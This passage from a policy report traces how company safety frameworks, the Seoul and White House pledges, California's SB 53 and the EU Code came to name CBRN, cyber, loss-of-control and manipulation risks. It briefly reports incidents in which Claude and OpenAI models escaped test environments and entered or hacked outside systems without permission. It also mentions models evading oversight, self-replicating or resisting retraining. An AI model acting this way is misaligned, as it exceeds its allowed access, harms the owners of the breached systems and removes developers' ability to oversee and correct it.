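Two conditions nevertheless pushed companies to name particular dangers. Companies had to be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and they had to give "specific examples" of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Nobody can test a model for severe risk in general, so a company has to pick a specific danger, such as a model helping a novice make a nerve agent. Doing this for several dangers produces a list.

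The pledge contains one hint about which risks companies should pick. Their thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements that their home governments had joined. Most governments have joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, but no comparable treaty covers mass manipulation by AI or models that escape control.

### The ministers' list

Governments were more specific than the companies. The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it, ministers described two ways a model could pose severe risks.

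One of the severe risks the ministers at Seoul named was that AI could help non-state actors with the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or with the means of delivering them. This wording takes little from the White House and G7 lists of 2023, which refer to barriers to entry and weapons design. It is closer to arms-control law: "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" are both terms in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the ministers cited in their next sentence along with the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The resolution also covers nuclear weapons, which the ministers left out.

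The other was by evading human oversight, for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". AI researchers use that phrase for a model copying itself and earning enough money to cover its own costs. Magic, an American start-up, used the same phrase as a category in its framework. Diplomats would be unlikely to come up with the phrase themselves, so specialists had probably advised on the text or officials had read their work.

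Ministers also planned to work with companies to define dangerous capabilities and thresholds before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. At the French summit, however, people pointed to the companies' choices as common ground. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports, under the heading "An emerging consensus", that developers often set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy.

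The ministers' list omitted cyberattacks, but most of the later company frameworks include them. The companies must therefore have got at least that category from somewhere else.

### Where the later companies found their categories

METR came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks and reported thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research.

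People following the summit saw these documents as the model for the new ones. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the pledge a commitment "to make responsible scaling policies", using Anthropic's name for its own framework. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies that already had something similar.

The table simplifies METR's December 2025 summary of the dangers in each framework.

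| Company | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN | Yes | AI research | No |
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical | Yes | Self-improvement | No |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | AI research; misalignment | Yes |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | AI research; self-replication | No |
| Naver | Biochemical | Not named | Loss of control | No |
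| Meta | Biological, chemical | Yes | No | No |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | No |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Autonomy, including AI research | No |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | AI research | No |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | No |
| Nvidia | CBRN | Yes | No | Yes |
| **First three** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Later nine** | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| **All twelve** | 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

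The cyber total leaves out Cohere, whose framework treats malware as one kind of malicious use alongside child sexual exploitation. The rows for the first three companies describe their frameworks as of December 2025, not the versions the newcomers could have read in 2024. But METR's August 2024 account shows that the earlier versions already covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy.

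Eleven companies list weapons risks, but only six cover all four CBRN types (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Magic and G42 cover only biological weapons.

The figure of eight for loss of control also overstates the companies' coverage, because it combines two different dangers. Six of the eight have a category for automated AI research or self-improvement, which can happen under full human control. Only four, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI, clearly name a model acting outside human control, with Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" somewhere in between. The companies' list therefore differs slightly from the legislators' list. American state laws name loss of control, whereas METR lists automated AI research among the three most common dangers in company frameworks.

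Some of the wording suggests that later companies read the earlier frameworks. OpenAI's highest level of biological and chemical risk includes a model that enables an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's highest level for CBRN weapons also refers to an expert and uses the words "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat". METR quotes the second version of OpenAI's framework, so the match does not prove which company wrote the phrase first. OpenAI is the more likely source because it published its first version before Seoul, and Microsoft published its framework afterwards. Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", which looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds". Microsoft's ratings of low, medium, high and critical resemble OpenAI's, but security engineers have long used the same scale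 to grade software flaws.

Copying isn't the only possible explanation for the similar lists. METR had promoted the format and published its comparison six months before the deadline, so a newcomer could have taken the usual categories from that comparison without reading any company's framework. Some newcomers could also build on their own earlier work. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were among six companies that published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Companies that build similar models may also worry about similar things.

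Cohere signed the same pledge but wrote a very different list. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR describes it as focused on risks in particular fields of use and not solely on catastrophe. The pledge evidently allowed such a list, so something other than its text must have led most companies to the same few dangers. The most obvious candidate is the frameworks that were already published.

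### How many companies kept the promise

According to METR's list, ten of the first 16 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Seven of the nine American signatories had published one, compared with three of the seven from other countries. The other two companies on METR's list, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the first 16 signatories.

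The timing suggests the deadline mattered. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after the summit in France, up from three at the time of Seoul ten months earlier. It still counted twelve in December. If companies had been publishing simply because their models were becoming more capable, the number should have kept rising.

Many of the frameworks do not fully follow the pledge. Nine of the twelve have capability thresholds, while Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's do not. These three may still comply, because the pledge also allowed thresholds based on estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. The promise to stop is harder to reinterpret, since it covered both development and deployment. Only six of the first 16 signatories set conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI set conditions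 for halting deployment alone.

METR's comparison covers what companies wrote but not whether they followed it. METR also invented the format, so it isn't a wholly disinterested judge of whether it works. The Forum post said in 2024 that people gave "almost no attention" to the contents of these documents or to whether companies followed them, and that OpenAI was not yet complying with its own. The pledge gave no outside body the power to check compliance.

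Signatories could also change their approach later if they published their reasons. In February 2025, OpenAI rated its deep research model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, but of these four, the second version of its framework covers only the chemical and biological risks. Because the Seoul pledge set no fixed list of dangers, OpenAI did not have to justify dropping the other two as a departure from one.

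### How lawmakers' lists reached company frameworks

California's SB 53 later supplied a definition of catastrophic risk, which the Seoul pledge lacked, and tied the thresholds in a developer's framework to it. The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so legislators were asking companies to consider what other companies do.

Nvidia's framework contains the best evidence that a company took categories from a legal text. It lists cyber offence, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. The first draft of the EU Code, from November 2024, has all four under almost the same names and in the same order, with loss of control and automated AI research in between. No other company in METR's comparison lists both manipulation and discrimination. The European drafters later took discrimination off their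 fixed list, so Nvidia's framework seems to preserve an earlier version of that list.

Google DeepMind is a less certain case. The third version of its framework includes "Harmful Manipulation", the Code's name for its fourth risk, and Google signed the Code. But researchers had worried about persuasive AI for years, and a shared two-word name is weak evidence that Google DeepMind took the category from the Code.

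METR also made the European list easier for companies to adopt by writing a sample policy that any company may copy freely. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for a "hypothetical frontier AI developer" and draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code. It uses the Code's four risks and takes their definitions almost word for word. An older version followed the Code's third draft, so METR began turning the Code into a sample policy before the Code was final.

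METR revised the August template in November 2025, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. The new version cites the Californian law as a source and marks which passages come from it and which from the Code. It keeps the same four risks, including manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover. A company that has to satisfy both sets of rules would probably do the same, because writing one framework with the longer list is simpler than writing two. The European list could therefore spread to companies' American operations without any American legislature adopting it. In August the drafters wrote that the template did not necessarily represent their ideal framework, and in November they added that they did not believe it reduced risks to acceptable levels.

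The template is not any company's policy, so it shows only how the Code's list could reach companies, not that it did. Lists that share a heading may also differ in what they cover. The August version has a section titled "CBRN", but its threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR left out radiological weapons because it expected them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because AI can't overcome the difficulty of getting the material. Loss of control has two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for sabotage of the developer's own safety work. For manipulation, METR left a note that someone should define a measurable threshold. A company that filled in the template would have the full European list, but would have to work out for itself how to test for manipulation.

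### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here refers to AI in general.

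Unlike the Seoul pledge, the accord names dangers. Under it, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and make sure models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The accord does not name nuclear or radiological weapons or manipulation, though "areas like" leaves the list open. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers requires the published thresholds that were the core of the Seoul pledge.

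Cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons are the only dangers that all six signatories already covered in METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta and OpenAI did not cover nuclear or radiological weapons, Meta and Nvidia did not cover automated AI research or loss of control, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia covered manipulation. We would expect a text like this one if it had been negotiated so that no signatory had to add a category. Officials could also have reached a similar list without the companies' help, since the White House had already asked for tests in "bio, cyber, and other safety areas" in its 2023 pledge.

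The signatories seem to have added the clause on unintended hacking in response to events rather than an earlier list. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause to incidents that three signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. The clause covers only part of loss of control. It would not cover a model that secretly resisted retraining without breaking into anything, although the duty to monitor alignment might still apply.

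Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal law that used the accord's list would cover fewer dangers than the state definition that OpenAI had urged Congress in June to adopt.

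## Did the industry's own forum standardise the categories?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six American AI companies as members, did not create the shared list and has not made its members' lists match. Its publications mostly record what the members already do. They could matter more in future, because an American standards committee has begun work on a frontier AI standard that the forum's director publicly supports.

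### Six companies and a small budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House published the voluntary commitments that all four had signed. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, a day before the Seoul commitments, according to the forum's *Publications* page. The forum still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a US House of Representatives subcommittee (published as *The AI Security Landscape*).

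Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Each member has one seat on the board, and four of the six directors have job titles in policy or public affairs. According to its *Our mission* page, the forum has the tax status of a business association and does not lobby.

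At the launch, the founders also promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*). The forum still promised one on its website in September 2024, but two years later the website's account of the forum's governance no longer mentioned the board.

### How the forum's list took shape

The first papers were about methods: red-teaming in October 2023, measuring computing power in May 2024, and good practice in safety testing in July 2024. Briefs in November 2024 and February 2025 covered the parts of a safety framework and its thresholds. The table shows which dangers the main later outputs cover, and none lists the manipulation of people.

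| Date | Output | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Brief on types of biological safety test | Biological | No | No |
| Mar 2025 | Information-sharing agreement | CBRN | Yes | "Model autonomy" |
| Apr 2025 | Report on testing for dangerous capabilities | CBRN | Yes | "Some categories" of autonomous behaviour |
| May 2025 | Brief on biosafety thresholds | Biological | No | No |
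| June 2025 | Report on risk categories and thresholds | CBRN | Yes | Yes, including automated AI research |
| Feb 2026 | Report on cyber risks | No | Yes | Only attacks that a model carries out alone |
| July 2026 | Brief on testing in several languages | CBRN | Yes | No |

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report in its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series has the fullest list of categories. Forum staff surveyed the members' safety frameworks and wrote that "consensus is emerging" on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last category covers both models that act against people's intentions and models that rapidly improve themselves, for example by automating AI research. A few weeks later, the EU Code's experts grouped much the same risks under loss of control. The dates are too close to show whether either text influenced the other.

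The staff also explained what makes a risk suitable for these frameworks. The model should add to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines make possible. The harm should be severe, large in scale, and either sudden or hard to reverse, and there should be a credible path to it.

These tests explain some omissions better than others. Biased hiring software causes harm gradually, and a court can order a remedy. But mass manipulation just before an election might change the result before anyone noticed, and few countries rerun elections. The staff did not discuss this case. They wrote that countries generally acknowledge the risks in the frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. This is a partly circular reason for a short list, since some governments recognise the same risks because they copied one another's texts.

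The members also agree on less than the three headings suggest. The staff wrote only that every member's framework covers "two or more" of them, and Meta's has no category for autonomy. By METR's comparison, the six members' frameworks had only chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks in common.

### Closer definitions for biology and cyber

Biology has had the most attention. Of the 18 issue briefs the forum had listed by September 2026, five are specifically about it. Biosafety specialists from inside and outside the companies met regularly to discuss tests and thresholds. One brief sorted test results into those to publish, share with trusted experts or keep private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns of models "lowering barriers to creating known or even novel biological threats", which is close to the White House's 2023 wording.

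By March 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had added a workstream on nuclear risks to those on biology, cyber, security and safety frameworks. It had none on loss of control or manipulation, though it touched on control in a January 2026 brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

The February 2026 report on cyber risks, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series, shows that the members agree only partly on the details. Their frameworks typically have some version of two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. But the companies differ on who the attacker is and what counts as an attack. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, while Microsoft's highest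 level also covers experts with ample resources. Meta includes large-scale fraud and scams. Forum staff acknowledged that the members had not agreed on what "significant" help means.

Two of the definitions share unusual wording. Anthropic's mentions "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware", and Microsoft's has the same words with "or" in place of the comma. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Very probably, one company copied the other or both copied a third text. The wording could have spread through the forum, but company frameworks are public, so either company's staff could have read the other's.

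### What the members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the companies' experts and lawyers had spent a year working out the agreement's scope. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm to society, and the forum's examples are CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. The examples don't include mass manipulation, though it would fit the definition.

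The agreement may do more to standardise the categories than the published reports do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer biological and cyber questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses, with datasets for testing the answers. Using the same tests can lead companies to use the same categories, and outsiders can't see these tests. The forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

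Members also use this channel to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese competitors training models on the outputs of American ones. Meserole told Congress that such copying is a safety problem, because a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair point, but the companies would have a commercial reason to worry about copying even if it were safe.

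### Signs of influence

The forum had its best opportunity to influence members before the French summit of February 2025, when Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had to publish frameworks and the forum was issuing briefs on how to write them. The three companies still produced different lists. Google DeepMind has since moved further from the forum's list. The forum surveyed the second version of its framework in June 2025, and the third version added manipulation as a category.

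Lawmakers have also used definitions and thresholds that differ from the industry's. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, while California and the EU use computing power. In its June 2025 report, the forum said frameworks are meant for economic damage on the scale of "tens of billions of dollars", far above California's $1 billion. California's law also omits the first of the members' two cyber thresholds, which concerns help for human attackers.

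The forum's influence on the evidence is easier to document. Its founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work including biosafety tests and the detection of deceptive models. A second round, in November 2025, gave $5.2 million for work including biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. That test was the main outside evidence on biological weapons in the California report. This evidence was therefore less independent of the AI companies than it looked, although a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until 2025, and the funding doesn't make the results wrong.

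The forum has also worked directly with American agencies. It was a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024, and it filed five public comments between September 2024 and March 2026. The forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked the federal standards agency to distinguish more clearly between frontier AI and other AI in a planned testing standard. The forum gave biology and cybersecurity as the reasons and cited its own earlier work. The comments don't show whether the agencies acted on its requests.

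The strongest sign of influence so far is INCITS 594, a planned American standard for managing "unique risks" from frontier AI. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, the body that accredits American standards developers, gives cyber and biological threats as examples of those risks and quotes Meserole in support of the project. ANSI also chose Meserole to moderate a session on the subject at its July conference. However, ANSI did not say in its announcement who proposed the standard, and it invited people from government, universities and civil society to take part.

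A finished standard could have legal effects even if no legislature adopted it, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The forum presents its reports as describing such a consensus, so a company could cite them to a regulator.

### Technical help or early control?

Defenders of this work can point out that companies had usable methods before regulators did. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international risk standards, describes the frameworks as a rapid response to "pressing governance needs". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, names the forum and the federal standards agency as suited to further technical research. Competing companies that compare their tests can find mistakes that none would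 find alone. They also have a practical reason to agree, because several members' frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if competitors release similar models without them.

The less favourable view is that regulated companies are deciding early what regulation will cover. CBRN weapons concern very few of a chatbot's users, whereas rules on manipulation or discrimination would affect products used daily by hundreds of millions of people. A forum run by the companies therefore has an interest in the shorter list, and it has no visible outside board to argue for a longer one. The forum doesn't lobby, but it can still shape rules by answering an agency's request for comments.

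The short list alone can't settle the matter, because honest specialists in catastrophic risk might well choose the same dangers. But the White House had named weapons and cyber capabilities before the forum existed, and the EU made manipulation one of its four named risks within weeks of the forum's June 2025 report. These dates are good evidence against the strong claim that the forum fixed the scope of regulation, but weaker evidence that it filled a technical gap, since its members still can't say how much help to an attacker is "significant".

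Records of the forum's meetings would be the best evidence, particularly if they showed that someone had proposed covering manipulation and the others had refused. The drafts of INCITS 594 may be the next best evidence. If outsiders propose more categories and the committee rejects them at the companies' request, the less favourable view will look much stronger. If the committee adopts the forum's definitions after outsiders have tested and corrected them, the companies will have supplied something regulators needed.

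### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) identifies the main concerns as restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing information. Agreeing on the definition of a risk is very different from restricting output or dividing up markets. If six companies agree on what counts as a dangerous cyber capability, each can still sell whatever it likes. If they also agree that nobody will release a model with that capability before June, customers lose products they might otherwise have had. According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a coordinated pause is the form of cooperation "most likely to raise antitrust concerns".

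Legal doubt can still discourage more modest cooperation. An article in Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited a 2025 joint safety evaluation to models they had already released. This caution may partly explain why the forum describes an "emerging" consensus and lets each member set its own thresholds, though the members may also disagree. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

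Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share. In February 2026 the two federal antitrust agencies had invited comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety. In July, senators introduced a bill on sharing information about frontier AI risks, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported another attempt in September.

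The request for an antitrust exemption became more controversial when companies sought one that would let them slow development together. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit accusing the four companies of already coordinating a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

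These critics objected to a joint slowdown, not to common definitions of risk. But a law that protects only safety cooperation has to define which dangers count as safety issues, and legislators could take that list from the forum's information-sharing agreement.

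## What did AI companies ask governments to include or leave out?

In the United States, companies argued mostly about who should regulate frontier AI and how strictly, and rarely about which dangers a law should name. In Europe, they also argued about which dangers to list. Google and other developers asked for discrimination to be removed from the EU Code's fixed list, and the drafters removed it. Microsoft then asked for manipulation to be removed, but the drafters kept it.

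### Letters on the American bills

Companies' letters about SB 1047 in 2024 were mainly about liability and enforcement. Meta objected that developers who publish their models' weights would be liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked California legislators to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand. After Senator Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that rules for frontier models affect national security and so belong with the federal government. That argument works best against a bill limited to a few dangers like biological weapons, which are easy to present as a federal matter. It is weaker against one that also covers fraud and discrimination, because states have long had their own laws on those.

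In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a set of rules called the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS notes that Anthropic meant it for legislators, while other companies had written frameworks for their own use. Anthropic wanted large developers to publish how they assess and reduce CBRN risks and harm from "misaligned model autonomy", which is close to loss of control. It preferred disclosure to detailed technical rules, arguing that testing methods go out of date within months. CSIS ranks the proposal among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and was surprised that it didn't mention protecting model weights.

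Anthropic's proposal came out the same month as the SB 53 draft that made loss of control a separate category. But both dangers had already appeared in some form in earlier state bills, so Anthropic probably didn't introduce either category. Its support may have made them easier to keep. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, when the bill also covered cyberattacks and crimes by the model.

OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025) made the request for the company in an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He argued that the arrangement would avoid duplicated rules and that federal testers had security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacked. In a post introducing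 the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that 1,000 bills in state legislatures could create a "patchwork" of rules.

The letter doesn't name any risk categories, and the two routes would have led to quite different lists. Under the EU Code, a company would have had to assess manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't cover, while a federal agreement might have involved testing its models only for dangers to national security. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a longer list than California's to avoid a second set of rules, but it also wanted an option that might not involve a public list.

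California granted only a little of what OpenAI asked for. Under SB 53, federal rules can replace the state's incident reporting, but signing the EU Code does not count as compliance. The federal provision is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because legislators often accommodate federal rules without a company asking them to.

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August 2026 the company asked the state to make the law stricter, with mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The previous month, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*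 reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

OpenAI asked for new duties covering the period before release. It did not ask for a new category, since loss of control was already in the statute. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be needed. OpenAI had made the same point about costs in its 2025 letter to argue for exempting small developers.

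OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed, and repeated their calls for a federal law.

### The EU list from draft to draft

The EU Code is a better test of influence because its drafters published three drafts before the final text, and several company papers from those months are public. In the table, "listed" means a developer had to assess the risk in every case.

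| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, Mar 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, as loss of human oversight | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed, with persuasion | Listed, if large-scale and harmful | Listed, if harmful | Listed, if harmful |
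| Automated AI research | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | A source of risk |
| Discrimination | Listed, if large-scale | Listed, if large-scale and illegal | For "potential consideration" | An example for the wider search |

The company papers come from Germany's lobby register, where lobbyists file what they send to the federal government and parliament. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), for Google, and *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), for Microsoft, give the date and recipient of each paper. The companies sent the papers to German ministries and members of parliament, so they show what the companies wanted Germany to support. The companies may also have made the same arguments directly to the Code's drafters, in one of the drafters' surveys or meetings.

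These papers are a small sample. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver et al., 2025) reports 354 responses to the survey on the first draft and 336 on the second.

### Discrimination

A group of unnamed developers asked for discrimination to be removed from the list. Their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google sent to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February 2025, argued that discrimination is not specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. It also argued that discrimination depends so much on how people use a model that a developer can hardly measure it in advance. For example, an employer who uses a chatbot to rank job applicants writes the instructions and decides what to do with the ranking. In its own *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google more generally wanted the list to cover only risks that developers can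 effectively reduce in the model itself.

Civil society groups, by contrast, had asked for broader coverage. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), in its comments on the first draft, asked the drafters to broaden the category and remove the condition that discrimination be "large-scale". It pointed to evidence of serious bias in current models, which people were likely to use for many kinds of decisions. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) proposed adding seven risks, including environmental damage, job losses and AI developers becoming "too big to fail".

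The companies had a point about measurement, but their criterion would exclude more than discrimination if the drafters applied it strictly. Whether a model can attack an electricity company also depends on its tools and internet access. A developer can test a model's hacking skills in an artificial network, and can test for discrimination by giving the model thousands of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Neither test would show exactly what happens in real use.

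In the third draft, about two weeks after Google sent the paper, discrimination had become a risk for "potential consideration". Developers had to deal with it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, concluded that the "tech giants got their way". The investigators had seen confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft made this request in identical words.

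The joint paper may have caused the change, since the timing fits and the companies got exactly what they asked for. The best reason for doubt is in the paper itself, where the developers wrote that the chairs had themselves suggested removing discrimination, in an open question on their feedback form. So the chairs were already considering the idea when the developers wrote the paper. The companies may have persuaded the chairs or merely supported a decision the chairs would have made anyway. They may also have prompted the question, perhaps at an earlier meeting with the chairs.

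The third draft's condition about "high-impact capabilities" closely resembles the companies' argument, but both follow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so the similar wording doesn't show whether the companies influenced the draft.

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected strongly in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), telling the EU commissioner responsible for technology that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention". A joint civil society letter published by CDT (2025) warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to include. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also called the Code's approach to fundamental rights an "outlier at global level". That criticism is fair compared with the G7 code, which covers discrimination, but less so compared with the American state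 laws, which don't.

The final Code included discrimination in the wider search for risks that developers must carry out, which gave the critics back part of what they had lost. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* credits feedback on earlier drafts for this wider coverage. The Partnership had submitted feedback itself, so it had some reason to think feedback mattered. Its evidence is about as good as the campaigners' evidence that industry influenced the third draft, since in both cases a request was followed by a matching change.

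### Automated AI research

The first draft's six risks included models that automate AI research because, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they could greatly speed up AI development and make it less predictable. The second draft, published a month later, dropped this category and kept the five risks listed in MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. In their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had little time between receiving feedback and publishing. They said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details, though removing a risk was a larger change than that suggests.

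The February papers from Google, Microsoft and the group of developers came two months after the removal, so they can't explain it, and none of them mentions automated research. The known complaints from December 2024 are more general and did not come from the largest companies. CDT asked the drafters to consider how likely "theoretical risks" were, as well as how severe. Hugging Face warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft that risks with more recent evidence would get too few resources. Either complaint might have made the drafters more willing to cut a speculative category, but neither organization clearly asked them to cut this one.

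The drafters may also have made the change simply to tidy the list, since automated research is a way other dangers could come about. Few relevant submissions are public, so there is no good reason to attribute the change to any particular group.

### Manipulation

According to Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft's entry on persuasion and manipulation covered election interference, loss of trust in the media, and even the oversimplification of knowledge. The second draft narrowed it to "large-scale, harmful manipulation". In their February paper, the developers called this an improvement and welcomed the removal of misinformation and "homogenization of knowledge", but they did not ask for the whole category to be removed.

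In April, Microsoft asked for manipulation to be moved to the optional risks, where discrimination already was. It made the request in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to Germany's economics ministry. One of its reasons was that the AI Act already bans certain manipulative techniques. For the other, it evidently reused the passage on discrimination from the developers' February paper and changed the name of the risk. The two papers share a run of 27 words, from "is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities" to "difficult to measure at the model".

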